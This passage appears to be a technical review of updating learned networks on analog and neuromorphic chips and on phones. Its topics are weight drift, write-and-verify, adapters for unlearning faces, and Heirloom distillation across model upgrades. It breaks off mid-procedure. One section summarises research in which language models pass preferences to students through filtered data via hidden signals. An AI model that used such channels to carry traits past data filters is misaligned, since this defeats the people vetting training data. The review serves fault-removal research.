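A developer investigating a faulty unit may want to copy its learned weights into a software model. Müller and colleagues describe how this works on the full BrainScaleS-2 chip, which has 512 neurons. The software represents each weight with two synapses, one that excites the neuron and one that inhibits it, and automatically chooses their locations on the chip. After on-chip learning, it reads both values from these locations and converts them into one signed weight in PyTorch, a common machine learning library. For example, a value of 12 on the exciting synapse and 0 on the inhibiting one becomes +12. The developer can then save the network like any other PyTorch model.

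This recovers the stored numbers but not the circuits' gains. In the toy example, the developer would read 0.44 from one unit and 0.66 from the other and might suspect a fault, although the two neurons behave identically. To reproduce a fault in software, the developer also needs measurements of how that chip responds.

Because the program places neurons on the chip automatically, a software update that changed its placement method could move learned weights to different circuits, as in the Pong test. A checkpoint should therefore record the placement and the calibration along with the weights.

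Müller and colleagues also moved a software-trained network to the chip. Its task, called Yin-Yang, was to decide whether a point in the yin-yang symbol lies in the yin, the yang or one of the dots. The network scored 98.9% in software and 94.0% after they rounded its values to the chip's precision. After a few rounds of training with the chip in the loop, it scored 95.8% on the chip. They reported no on-chip score from before this training, so it is unclear how much the training corrected for the analog circuits.

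### Sending targets to DYNAP-SE

An update for such a chip could contain the network's target outputs instead of weights. Haag, Metzner and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-signal implementation of feedback-control optimizer for single-layer Spiking Neural Networks*, trained a DYNAP-SE chip this way, though to test a learning method rather than to repair a fleet.

The chip has 1,024 analog neurons. To reduce the effect of differences between them, the researchers used ten for each neuron in the network and averaged their firing rates. If single neurons differed randomly by 20%, groups of ten would differ by about 6%. They also set each weight by the number of parallel connections between two groups rather than by the strength of individual synapses, which is noisy.

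Each output neuron has two control neurons. One raises its activity when it fires below its target rate, and the other lowers its activity when it fires above. The weights then change by

w_new = w_old + η × feedback × input

where η is the learning rate. If an output should fire at 20 spikes per second but fires at 14, the feedback is positive and the active inputs gain weight. As the output approaches its target, the feedback and the changes shrink. The rule doesn't need to know whether the output was too low because of a wrong weight or a weak transistor.

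The control circuit itself needed calibration first, in three steps:

1. The researchers corrected the rates of the input and target spikes.
2. They measured how the neurons' output rose with the number of connections, to find the usable range of weights.
3. They adjusted the control neurons until the feedback was proportional to the error.

An error in step 1 would be hard to learn away, because the rule moves the output toward whatever target it receives.

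The chip classified every example correctly in a simple two-class task. On Yin-Yang it scored 67%, compared with 63% for a simulation of the same network and 66% for a conventional one-layer network. The low score therefore comes mainly from having only one layer, and the BrainScaleS-2 network that reached 95.8% had more than one.

The researchers could observe only part of the chip's internal state. They also could not directly monitor the separate circuit that generated the input and target spikes, so they routed its spikes through spare neurons on the chip and counted them there. The host computer estimated the feedback from the control neurons' spikes, calculated the new weights, rounded them to whole connections and wrote them to the chip. A product would need a processor to do this work, and its developer would have to judge a repair mostly by the chip's output spikes.

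### Saving up changes for ferroelectric synapses

Rounding can erase learning that happens through many small changes. If a synapse can change only in steps of 0.04, a hundred changes of 0.001 could all round to zero. In *Personalized Spiking Neural Networks with Ferroelectric Synapses for EEG Signal Processing*, Garg, Song and colleagues (2026) avoid this by adding up the small changes in digital memory and writing to the synapse only when the total passes a threshold.

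A ferroelectric synapse stores its weight in a thin film whose electrical resistance changes after a voltage pulse. Small weight changes accumulate until their total passes a threshold. For example, on a scale from 0 to 1 with a threshold of 0.025, three changes of 0.01 add up to 0.03, which triggers one upward pulse and resets the total to zero. The threshold reduces the number of writes, which use energy and wear out the device.

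The change from a pulse depends on the weight's current value, so it isn't exactly 0.03. Garg and colleagues fitted a formula to a real device, and under that formula an upward pulse adds about 0.046 to a weight of 0.5 but only 0.012 to a weight of 0.9. Downward pulses change the weight by different amounts than upward ones. An upward pulse followed by a downward one takes a weight from 0.5 to about 0.47, so a developer can't reverse a fix by sending the opposite pulses.

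Garg and colleagues compared two ways of getting a network onto the device for a brain-computer interface, which uses one second of electrical signals to decide whether a person is imagining moving the left or right hand. In the first, training follows the device's behavior from the start. In the second, the network is first trained with ordinary software, then coarse, noisy copies of its weights are transferred to the device and tuned there. They simulated all the training.

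| Training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Software only | 80.4% |
| Device model from the start, threshold of 2.5% | 79.5% |
| Device model from the start, threshold of 7.5% | 78.9% |
| Software weights copied with 25% noise, then tuned | 79.1% |
| Software weights copied with 50% noise, then tuned | 78.8% |

The scores varied by 2 to 3 points between groups of test subjects, so neither method is clearly better. For a fleet, copying and tuning is more practical because the developer does most of the training once. Most of the recovery came in the first pass or two through the training data.

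However, the simulation probably underestimates the problem. The noise was different for every weight, so many of the errors at a neuron cancelled out. A neuron with the wrong gain makes the same error on all its inputs, so those errors don't cancel. This was the case in Jin and Chaffey's circuits, where copying did more damage. The device model also came from measurements of a single synapse.

Garg and colleagues then retrained the last two layers of the network trained on the device model for each person, using about 34 labeled recordings per person. This raised accuracy by 1.8 points to 81.3%. These layers have 66,048 weights, so running totals of two bytes per weight would need about 132 kilobytes. A checkpoint should include these totals because one just below the threshold can trigger a pulse on the next example.

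### What to put in the update

For an analog fleet, the corrected weights are at best a starting point. Each unit also needs inputs to try them on, the outputs it should produce, and a procedure for adjusting the weights until its actual outputs match. The developer doesn't always have to send all three, because the firmware may already contain the procedure and the unit may have saved suitable inputs.

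The inputs vary widely in size. A Yin-Yang example is two coordinates and a label, or about 3 bytes. The DYNAP-SE network settled after roughly 10,000 examples, or about 30 kilobytes, which the pump sensor from the earlier example could download in a day and a half. One brain recording has 64 channels with 160 values each. At two bytes per value, that is about 20 kilobytes, so the same sensor could receive one recording a day.

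The procedure should also limit how far it can change the weights and stop if accuracy doesn't improve. If it uses only the developer's examples, it may erase what the owner taught the device, so it should include some of the owner's examples. The procedure doesn't have to adjust every weight. *OpenMENA* (2025), an open-source board for analog memory chips, leaves the written weights as they are and compensates for their errors by tuning later values, such as the constants added to each output.

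### Restoring a checkpoint after drift

Analog circuits also change with age, so a checkpoint can no longer suit the chip it came from. Suppose unit B saves its corrected weight of 0.66 while its gain is 0.8. Over the next few months the gain falls to 0.7, and learning raises the weight to 0.76 to keep the neuron firing on the second spike. If the unit then restores the checkpoint, the weight is exactly as saved, but its effect is only 0.66 × 0.7 = 0.46, and the original fault returns because the neuron fires on the third spike.

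Weights drift too if they are stored in analog memory. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (2026) gives estimates for one type of resistive memory, which stores a weight as an electrical resistance. The weights were accurate to about 5.7 bits one second after writing, 4.4 bits after an hour and 3.9 bits after five days. A digest of the values read back would therefore almost never match the saved one, so the unit has to accept values within a tolerance.

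Restoring only the weights that a fix changed leaves the chip with a mix of old and newly written cells. In the drift model that *VeRA+* (2026) uses for resistive memory, the average drift grows with the logarithm of time. A cell written 60 days ago has drifted about 3.8 times as far as one written a minute ago, so a single correction for the whole chip can't suit both. Rewriting every cell would make their ages equal again, but it would use more energy and add wear.

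Corrections can recover much of the lost accuracy. Brazzini, Filippeschi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Impact of Retention Loss on Inference Accuracy*, measured 60 days of drift in memory cells that store weights as electric charge, then simulated its effect on an image classifier with an initial accuracy of 93.7%. Recalculating the averages and spreads the network uses to rescale its signals gave an accuracy of 59.6%. Doing this and adjusting the voltage used to read the cells gave 91.4%. The recalculation needs sample inputs but no labels, so a unit could do it with data it has saved.

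Some newer devices drift much less, including the phase-change memory in *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads* (2026). For devices that drift more, a checkpoint should include a few test inputs and the outputs the network gave for them when the checkpoint was saved. After restoring the weights, the unit can run the same inputs and tune itself until the outputs match. For the Yin-Yang network, a hundred such records would take about 500 bytes, with one byte for each of the two coordinates and three firing rates.

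## Keeping changes in digital memory beside an analog network

A developer can leave the analog weights as they shipped and put every later change in ordinary digital memory. In *Parameter Efficient Machine Unlearning on Hybrid Resistive Memory based Compute-in-Memory Accelerators*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) built such a system around a resistive memory chip and used it to remove one person from a face recognition network and add another. They did not patch a fleet of devices, but removing something a network has learned is close to what many fixes have to do.

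### Setting a resistive cell

A resistive memory cell stores a weight as its conductance, or how easily current flows through it. The current equals the voltage times the conductance, so the cell multiplies the two. The cells in a column share a wire, which adds up their currents. With 0.2 volts on a cell with a conductance of 50 microsiemens (µS) and 0.1 volts on a cell of 20 µS, the wire carries 10 + 2 = 12 microamps.

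Voltage pulses in one direction raise a cell's conductance, and pulses in the other direction lower it. The effect of a given pulse varies from cell to cell, and from one time to the next in the same cell. Chips therefore use write-and-verify, in which they apply a pulse, read the cell and repeat until the value is close enough to the target. *Compact and Energy-Efficient Memristive Spiking Neuromorphic Accelerator for Bio-inspired Interception Tasks* (2026) describes this procedure for a spiking chip.

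Programming a cell more precisely takes more pulses. On the chip that Lin and colleagues used, getting within 1 µS of the target took about 50 programming cycles per cell on average. The weights ranged from 10 to 80 µS, so 1 µS is about 1.4% of the range. A 128 × 128 array has 16,384 cells, so rewriting it all takes about 819,200 cycles.

The readings can also be wrong, making the chip stop too early or move a correct cell away from its target. Choi, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *HARP*, simulated severe read noise and found that conventional write-and-verify reduced an image classifier's accuracy by over 20%. They then read the cells of each column together in different combinations and calculated the individual values from the results. This took no more readings per column, but each reading contained information about every cell, so much of the noise averaged out and the accuracy loss fell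 to 0.6%.

### How many rewrites a cell can take

Writing also wears out the cells. *Hamun* (Sabri, Riera and González, 2025) puts the usual limit at between a million and a billion writes, after which a cell sticks at one value. Lin and colleagues tested a cell for 30,000 cycles and it still worked. If a cell lasted only that long, and each programming cycle caused as much wear as a test cycle, it would last for 600 complete rewrites, enough for one a month for 50 years. Wear alone therefore does not rule out occasional fixes.

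Frequent learning is a bigger problem. *Efficient Calibration for RRAM-based In-Memory Computing using DoRA* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) considers a calibration that goes through 120 examples 20 times and updates the weights after each one. That makes 2,400 updates, so a cell that lasts 100 million writes allows about 41,667 calibrations if each update takes one write. But at 50 programming cycles per update, the cell would last for 833 calibrations, or a little over two years at one calibration a day.

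A stuck cell also interferes with a fix because the unit can't store the corrected weight there. Write-and-verify at least detects the problem, since the cell stops responding to pulses. Different cells fail on different units, so a fix that rewrites the array may install only partially on some of them.

### A small correction beside the array

Lin and colleagues write the base model to the resistive cells once. Later changes go into an adapter, a small set of added weights in digital SRAM. Together, the two give the layer the weights

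W + BA

where W is the base matrix in the analog cells, and A and B are two much smaller digital matrices. For an input x, the analog array calculates Wx. A digital circuit multiplies x by A, multiplies the result by B and adds this correction to the array's output.

The adapter's rank is how many numbers A passes to B. With 128 inputs, 128 outputs and a rank of 6, A reduces the inputs to six numbers and B turns those into 128 corrections. Each matrix has 6 × 128 = 768 values, so the adapter has 1,536, compared with 16,384 in W.

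In a layer with two inputs and two outputs, W might have the rows (0.5, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.4). The array turns the input (1, 0.5) into 0.6 and 0.3. If A is (1, −1) and B is (0.2, 0), A turns the same input into 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and B turns that into corrections of 0.1 and 0. Adding the corrections gives outputs of 0.7 and 0.3, as if the first row of W had been (0.7, 0), though no analog cell has changed.

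A rank-6 adapter is too small to make every possible correction. If a fix changes seven weights and no two of them share a row or column, the adapter can only approximate it.

At one byte per value, the adapter takes 1,536 bytes, which the pump sensor in the earlier example could download in under two hours. As on Akida, the SRAM contents need a backup copy in flash. The unit must load this copy before it starts inference, or it will run the base model without the fix.

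### Faces, voices and picture styles

Lin and colleagues ran the face recognition test on a fabricated chip with a rank-6 adapter. After the network had learned to recognize five people, they trained the adapter to remove one of them and then to add someone new. They compared this with rewriting the analog weights at each stage. Their charts show higher accuracy with the adapter, which they attribute to avoiding repeated programming errors, but they do not state the percentages.

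The other two networks were too large for the chip, so the researchers simulated its circuits. One was a spiking network that recognized speakers by voice. It also started with five people, and the researchers then removed one and added another. The other network generated pictures in four artistic styles. They removed cartoon and abstractionism and added impressionism and the style of Monet. Rewriting the analog weights gave pictures of similar quality to those made with the adapter when there was no programming noise, but much worse pictures with realistic noise.

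The table shows how many times smaller each measurement was with the adapter. The first number in each pair is for removal and the second for addition.

| Test | Training updates, compared with training all the analog weights | Write energy, compared with rewriting all the analog weights | Energy to run the network, compared with a GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, on the chip | 37, 28 | 93, 70 | 28, 13 |
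| Speakers, simulated | 101, 50 | 255, 127 | 39, 15 |
| Picture styles, simulated | 148, 148 | 388, 388 | 59, 42 |

Another version of the paper gives smaller savings for the speaker test, about 25 times for training and 64 times for writing in both removal and addition, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. In every row, the saving in write energy is about 2.5 times the saving in training updates. Most of the energy saving therefore seems to come from changing fewer values, and a smaller part from using less energy per write.

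Rewriting every analog weight also takes more operations than any of the alternatives. If a fix needs to change only 30 cells, writing them directly takes about 1,500 programming cycles, roughly as many operations as writing an adapter's 1,536 values.

The GPU comparison mainly reflects the efficiency of analog computing, but the adapter itself adds work. Li, Ferro and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* that a similar design would take about 4% longer per layer than a fully analog one, if the digital circuits keep pace with the analog arrays.

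### Removing a person from the network

Ordinary training reduces a network's error on its examples. To remove a face, Lin and colleagues trained the adapter to increase the error on that person's pictures while keeping it low on everyone else's. A common measure of error is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct name. If p falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the error rises from 0.11 to 1.61. To remove the speakers and picture styles, they instead gave the examples to be forgotten random wrong labels and trained the adapter on those.

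Both methods need examples of what the network should forget. A door camera that has deleted its pictures of its owner for privacy can't use them later to make the network forget the owner's face. The camera also needs pictures of the people it should still recognize.

This kind of removal is approximate and not guaranteed. The base model does not change, so whatever it learned about the person is still in the analog cells, and switching off the adapter can bring it back. Being able to restore this information makes it easy to reverse a fix that removed the wrong thing, but it is a defect if the person has asked the company to delete their data.

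Exact removal requires either retraining without the person's data or a different design. *Privacy-Aware Lifelong Learning* introduced a design that guarantees exact removal, but tested it on conventional image networks.

The network can also mistake a removed person for someone else. After the removal, its internal representation of that person's face overlapped with that of another person it still recognized, and its representation of the removed speaker's voice overlapped with those of two others. A lock that should reject a former tenant might therefore admit them as a current one. Lin and colleagues treat the overlap as a sign of successful forgetting and do not report how often the network made this mistake. A developer would need to measure the error rate and add an "unknown" output.

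### Replacing an adapter and reversing the change

Rollback is much simpler for the adapter than for analog weights. A unit can store the old and new versions together in 3,072 bytes, try the new one and switch back if a self-test fails. Reversing a fix written into the analog cells would require a saved copy of the old weights and another 819,200 programming cycles, and the cells would return only to within a tolerance of their old values.

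The values in a developer's adapter are digital and the same on every unit, so an update manifest can list a fixed digest for the adapter, and each device can check its copy against it. This check doesn't work for analog weights because they drift.

One adapter has to work on many chips, and the analog weights behave differently on each. Li and colleagues trained adapters with simulated errors in the analog weights and drew new errors for every batch of examples, so the adapters could not fit one chip's errors. Eight adapters let a single analog language model perform eight tasks. The model and its adapters had 38.1 million parameters in total, compared with at least 168 million for eight separate models.

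They also tested something close to a repair. After ten simulated years of drift, the model scored 85.4 on a question-answering test with 8-bit converters between its analog and digital parts. With 6-bit converters it scored 60.8. Training a new adapter raised this to 74.2, recovering a little over half of the loss without changing the analog weights.

The type of adapter also affects how well it compensates for a fault. Dong and colleagues simulated 20% drift in a small image classifier, which lowered its accuracy from 65.6% to 45.1%. Adapters of the W + BA type raised accuracy to 52.1% at best. Adding a scaling factor for each output raised it to 61.4%, even with a rank of 1, and requires only 128 more values for a layer with 128 outputs.

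In both cases the fault was still in the analog weights. If a unit loses its adapter, the fault returns in full. Several fixes may also eventually need more rank than the adapter has. The developer could then have the unit write W + BA into the analog cells and clear the adapter. At the 100 nanoseconds per operation that Dong and colleagues assume, rewriting one 128 × 128 array would take under a tenth of a second. But a power cut during the rewrite would leave a mixture of old and new weights, so the unit must record its progress and keep a complete digital copy of the new weights.

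The adapter could also be stored in analog cells. Li, Wu and Chen (2026) simulated this for language models in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*. This design avoids a separate digital circuit for the adapter's calculations, but some changes are again too small to write. A model with 8 billion parameters scored 47.8 on a question-answering test when digital memory saved up the small changes, and 35.5 when the system discarded them. The unit would still need some digital memory, and it could no longer reverse a fix by switching between two digital adapters.

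### A developer's adapter and an owner's adapter

A unit could keep the developer's fixes in one adapter and what it learns from its owner in another. The weights would then be

W + B_d A_d + B_u A_u

where d marks the developer's adapter and u the owner's. Two rank-6 adapters take 3,072 values. An update can replace the first and leave the second alone, and the unit can freeze the developer's adapter while it learns. Lin and colleagues did not test this arrangement.

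Adapters that are stored separately still act on the same output. Suppose the correct output for an input is 1.0, but a fault in the base model makes it 0.7. Before the developer finds the fault, the owner's adapter learns to add 0.3. The developer then sends an adapter that also adds 0.3, and with both active the output is 1.3.

| | Developer's adapter off | Developer's adapter on |
|---|---|---|
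| Owner's adapter off | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Owner's adapter on | 1.0 | 1.3 |

The fix works on a new unit but makes this one worse. Further training could bring the owner's adapter back to zero, but the output would then fall to 0.7 if the developer withdrew the fix. The unit therefore has to save a copy of the owner's adapter before the update and restore that copy if it rolls back the developer's adapter.

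The two adapters interfere less if they respond to different inputs. In the two-input layer, a developer's A of (1, 0) responds only to the first input, and an owner's A of (0, 1) responds only to the second. Many real inputs would still activate both. Putting the adapters in different layers doesn't solve this, because a change to an earlier layer can disrupt a later one, just as a corrected feature extractor can disrupt a learned last layer.

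In *BID-LoRA*, Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) tried separate adapters in software, but divided them by purpose, with one to preserve old knowledge, one to learn and one to forget. They trained each adapter with the other two frozen. In each of six rounds of face recognition, the network forgot ten people, learned ten new ones and kept twenty. Accuracy on the forgotten people stayed below 1%, while overall accuracy on the others fell from 93.2% to 91.2%. Networks trained directly on the same people scored 95.7% in the first round and 95.9% in the last, so the gap grew from about 2.5 to 4.6 percentage points.

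The three adapters did better than a single shared one, but they also had about twice as many trainable values in total. In another test by Rachapudi and colleagues, doubling the rank from 4 to 8 raised overall accuracy from 57.8% to 74.2%, so some of the benefit may have come from the added size rather than from keeping the adapters separate. The researchers also merged the adapters into the base weights after training. On a resistive chip, merging them would mean rewriting the analog cells, and the developer could no longer withdraw a fix without affecting what the owner had taught the device.

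## Carrying learned preferences across a base-model upgrade: Heirloom

An adapter fits only one base model. If the developer replaces that model, the unit loses what its owner's adapter has learned unless it can transfer that learning to the new model. *Heirloom*, from November 2026, describes a way to do this on phones running language models with billions of parameters. These are not spiking networks, but the problem resembles the one a new feature extractor causes on Akida, where the learned layer is undamaged but no longer fits.

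### Why the old adapter no longer fits

The vendor first trains the phone's adapter on public examples of a task, such as choosing tags for films. The phone then trains it further on the owner's tags. This personal adapter takes up about 35 megabytes for the smallest model in the study.

One upgrade replaced Qwen3-1.7B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with Qwen3.5-2B. The old model has 28 layers. The new one has 24, and 18 of them work differently from the old layers, so many of the adapter's matrices have no matching place in the new model. The new model also has a larger vocabulary that is numbered differently, so the same number can stand for different pieces of text in the two models.

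The phone could train a new adapter if it still had the owner's tags. The researchers assume it has deleted them for privacy, though it may have kept the film descriptions.

### Recording the old model's answers and matching them

In the first phase, the phone runs the old personal model on each stored film description and saves the probability the model gives to each of 15 tags. The phone then unloads the old base model and loads the new one. In the second phase, it trains a new adapter, starting from a copy of the vendor's adapter for the new base, until the new model's probabilities match the saved ones. Researchers call this process distillation, the old model the teacher and the new model the student.

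A model gives each tag k a score z_k. The probability of tag ℓ is

p(ℓ) = exp(z_ℓ) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

Training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities p_S are from the teacher's probabilities p_T:

KL = Σ_ℓ p_T(ℓ)·ln(p_T(ℓ)/p_S(ℓ))

It is 0 when the two models agree exactly. With three tags, teacher scores of 2.0, 1.3 and 0.2 give the probabilities in the first row:

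| | Dark comedy | Violence | Romance | Divergence from teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Student before training | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.208 |
| Student after training | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.006 |

The two vocabularies don't have to match, because the phone compares tags rather than pieces of text. Saving all 15 probabilities also preserves the old model's second choices. In the tests, this raised accuracy by 1.8 to 3.3 percentage points over saving only the top tag. For tasks such as writing headlines, the old model writes an answer and the new one trains on it.

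Without the owner's tags, the phone can't measure accuracy to decide when to stop training. Instead, it can hold back a fifth of the descriptions and choose the training length that gives the lowest divergence on them. For film tags, a fixed eight passes through the descriptions worked about as well.

### Accuracy after three upgrades

The researchers tested film tagging on 19 users from LaMP, a public benchmark for personalization. Each user had tagged between 92 and 251 films. Besides the upgrade to Qwen3.5-2B, they tested upgrades from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B and from Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini.

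| Model | Qwen, to 2B | Qwen, to 4B | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old personal model | 54.3% | 58.9% | 57.0% |
| New model, vendor's adapter | 38.9% | 46.7% | 43.3% |
| New model, Heirloom with stored inputs | 56.2% | 59.5% | 56.7% |
| New model, Heirloom with public prompts | 53.8% | 58.0% | 55.1% |
| New model, Heirloom with generated prompts | 53.1% | 56.7% | 54.9% |
| New model, retrained with the owner's tags | 56.7% | 61.2% | 57.2% |

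With only the vendor's adapter, accuracy fell by 15.4 and 12.1 points on the two Qwen upgrades. Heirloom with stored inputs recovered all of that loss. Its small gains over the old model may be noise, because two identical retraining runs for the same user differed by 2 to 3 points on average.

Public prompts are film descriptions that the vendor supplies, and generated prompts are film descriptions that the new base model writes. Neither kind needs stored history, but both gave less accurate results than stored inputs, even with 512 prompts against a median of 83 stored inputs. The old model had trained on the stored films, so its answers to them largely reproduce the tags that the phone deleted.

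Heirloom works less well when the phone keeps only a small part of the user's history. In a test on product ratings, accuracy was 73.8% before the upgrade. After the upgrade, it was 72.9% with 128 of each user's 450 training reviews and 74.5% with all 450.

### Right answers that become wrong

A refresh keeps the base model's structure but changes its weights, so the old adapter still loads. Using it on the new base gives w_1 + d_i, the sum from the first section. In a test on a refresh of Qwen3-4B, accuracy fell by 7.2 points, from 58.9% to 51.6%.

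The change in accuracy understates how many answers changed. A negative flip is an input that the old model got right and the updated model gets wrong. Copying the adapter flipped 23% of the old model's right answers. Out of 1,000 films, the old model tagged about 589 correctly. The update broke about 135 of those answers and corrected about 62 others, leaving 516 right. Heirloom lost only 0.8 points of accuracy but flipped 13% of the old model's right answers.

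An owner will notice the 135 broken answers more than the 62 corrected ones. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that negative flips are most likely when an update adds classes. The extra errors after BrainChip added three words to its keyword network fit this pattern.

Heirloom's accuracy was 5.1 points lower when training started from the copied old adapter than when it started from the vendor's adapter, which contained nothing about the owner.

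### Time, energy and the way back

On a OnePlus 15 phone, moving one user's 83 film descriptions to the 4B model took 38 minutes and used 20% of the battery. Retraining with the owner's tags took about 10 minutes and used 5% because it needed fewer passes. The researchers estimated that using 512 public prompts would take over two hours and 60% of the battery, even with only four passes. These phones can do the work while they charge overnight, but many small sensors don't have that opportunity.

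The phone had to load one base model at a time for the 4B upgrade, because it had 2.2 gigabytes of free memory during training and the old base needed 3.9. The saved answers took 30 bytes per film and let the phone restart an interrupted training run without loading the old model again.

The new adapter replaces the old one after the move, so a phone that may have to reverse the upgrade should keep a copy of the old adapter. The phone could download the old base model again, because it is the same on every phone. In principle, the phone could also run Heirloom in the other direction to carry back what the owner had taught the new model, but the researchers did not test this or several upgrades in a row.

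### When the old model has the fault

Heirloom trains the new model to agree with the old one, whether or not the old one is right. For the upgrade to the 2B model, the average accuracies and flip rates imply that retraining with the owner's tags corrected about 30% of the old model's wrong answers, while Heirloom corrected about 21%. The researchers acknowledge that it tends to keep wrong decisions along with right ones. They did not test whether a fault planted in the old model would reach the new one.

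Heirloom reports a control in which the teacher, the old base model with the vendor's adapter, had learned nothing from the owner. On the 4B upgrade, training on this teacher's answers lowered the new model's accuracy from 46.7% to 43.9%. A developer who ships a better base model to remove a fault could therefore lose some of the improvement by training it on the old model's answers.

*Residual-as-Teacher* (Yamamoto and Wainwright, 2026) proves that, for one class of models, a student trained to match a biased teacher can keep a constant error however many examples it sees. For example, if the right answer is 10 and the teacher's estimates are always 20% too low, a student that copies the teacher learns 8.

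In their alternative, the teacher estimates the student's error. Suppose the right answer is 10 and the student starts at 0. The error is 10, the teacher estimates it as 8, and the student moves to 8. The remaining error is 2, the teacher estimates it as 1.6, and the student moves to 9.6, then to 9.92 in the next round. But measuring these errors requires examples with right answers, which Heirloom's phone has deleted.

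Distillation can be worthwhile even when the student inherits some of its teacher's mistakes. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) tested networks that decide whether a spray of particles in a collider came from a top quark. In all 30 combinations of teacher and student, the student repeated more of its teacher's false alarms than the same network did when trained without a teacher. Yet distillation removed more false alarms than it added. These students also trained on the right answers, which gave them a way to correct the teacher's mistakes that Heirloom's students lack.

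### Removing the fault during the move

A developer could try Heirloom on the door camera that learned a neighbor's face as the owner's. For a picture of the neighbor, the old network gives "owner" a probability of 0.9 and "stranger" 0.1. The new base model does not have this fault, but Heirloom would train it to give the same wrong answer.

The simplest remedy is to leave out the neighbor's pictures, but someone has to find them first, and the developer can't see them. Heirloom tested two filters, both meant to choose useful prompts, not to remove faults. One kept the prompts on which the personal model differed most from the model without personal training. It would tend to keep the neighbor's pictures, because the camera learned the mistake from its surroundings. The camera could use the same comparison to list a few pictures for the owner to check.

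Filtering may also miss a fault that affects the old model's answers to other inputs. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026), a language model that favored owls generated lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists came to favor owls too, even after the researchers had removed every reference to the preference. This happened only when the two models had the same base model or base models that behaved alike.

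Later experiments gave mixed results on hidden transfer between models with different bases. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of animal preferences between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student with the same base as its teacher became 16.8 points better at counting letters after training on answers to unrelated instructions, while a student with another base did not improve. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) detected weak transfer between models of different designs. Among students whose preference rose above that of every control, the median increase was 35.3 points for Pythia models with the same base and 2.5 points for pairs of different designs. Hidden transfer is therefore a bigger concern for a refresh than for an upgrade that changes the model's structure.

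Correcting the saved answers is more direct than filtering. The camera could replace 0.9 and 0.1 with 0.1 and 0.9 for each picture of the neighbor before training begins. For a fault that every unit shares, the developer could send a few examples with the right answers. Unlike filtering, corrected examples push the new model to treat similar pictures differently.

The developer could also repair the old model before using it as a teacher. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) suppressed Korean in a small language model trained on English and Korean. With a little more training on Korean, the model quickly recovered it. A new model, trained from random weights only on the suppressed model's answers, learned Korean much more slowly. In a related test, they trained the original bilingual model to match the answers of a model that had never been trained on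 Korean, but it still recovered Korean quickly. A clean base is therefore safer than one that continues from the faulty weights, as a refresh may do.

Repairing the teacher only partly carries its own risk. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) found that a student may amplify whatever bias remains.

Whichever remedy the developer chooses, the unit needs a separate test for the fault, because Heirloom's held-back inputs measure only agreement with the old model. On an uncorrected picture of the neighbor, a student that repeats the mistake has a divergence of 0, while one that gives the right answer with probability 0.9 has a divergence of 1.76. Choosing the lowest divergence therefore favors the faulty student. The fault test should use pictures not used in training, and a second set should check that the camera still recognizes its owner.

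A fixed set of tests can't cover every input. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for signs that an update had made a particular answer wrong. The new model's confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions, and comparisons with the old model often helped on harder math and programming. No sign was best for every task and update. Their experimental safeguard sends risky inputs to the old model, but this requires keeping that model and would bring back the door camera's fault.

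### Merging a shared adapter with a local one

If the base model stays the same, a unit can combine adapters without teaching a new one. Zou, Shisher and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Personalized Adaptation via Federated-Local Model Merging*, did this with a method called POTARA. Each device trains a local adapter on its own data and also helps train a shared adapter with other devices. If θ_s and θ_l are the weight changes that the shared and local adapters make, the merged change is

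θ = λθ_s + (1 − λ)θ_l

The share λ depends on how uncertain the two adapters' weights are:

λ = (b − c)/(a + b − 2c)

Here a is the uncertainty of the shared adapter, b that of the local one, and c the part they have in common. For a = 2, b = 6 and c = 1, the shared adapter gets a weight of 5/6 and the local one 1/6. The merged change then has an uncertainty of about 1.83, lower than that of either adapter.

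| Test | Local adapter | Shared adapter | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing images | 55.9% | 57.9% | 65.2% |
| Commonsense questions | 72.1% | 67.7% | 74.2% |

Some of the gain on images may come from the merged version's extra training, because local training alone reached 60.4% in another comparison. Zou and colleagues also assume that every mixture of the two adapters works about as well as the originals. This is plausible only when both adapters start from the same base, so POTARA can't replace Heirloom when the structure changes.

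In the previous section's example, the developer's and the owner's adapters each added 0.3 to a faulty output of 0.7, which overshot the correct 1.0. POTARA would take a weighted average of the two corrections, which would bring the output to 1.0. But on a unit whose owner's adapter adds nothing, the developer's 0.3 would shrink to 0.25 and the output would be 0.95. If the owner's adapter had learned to add 0.6 for some other input, only 0.1 of that 0.6 would remain. A learned fault would also shrink but not disappear. The method therefore suits general improvements better than a fix that has to take full effect on every unit.

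### A device with kilobytes of memory

Heirloom's saved answers would fit on a small device. The Akida keyword network has 36 classes, so at two bytes per score, its answers to 12 recordings would take 864 bytes, far less than the recordings. But the part that learns has to shrink from a 35-megabyte adapter to something like Akida's 4,320-byte last layer.

The learning method would also have to change, because Akida's last layer can't train on a set of probabilities. The host could give it the old network's top answer as the label, but this loses the second choices that improved accuracy on the phones. If the old network's top answer is wrong, the new layer learns it as if it were certain.

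A device with no stored inputs would need the developer to send some. The pump sensor's connection could deliver about 40 recordings a day at 490 bytes each. These recordings could include the developer's own words, but not words that only one owner has taught the device.

The update also has to run in a different order, because the old network must answer before the new one replaces it. With MCUboot's two slots, a unit could do this as follows:

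1. Download the new image to the secondary slot while the old firmware keeps running.
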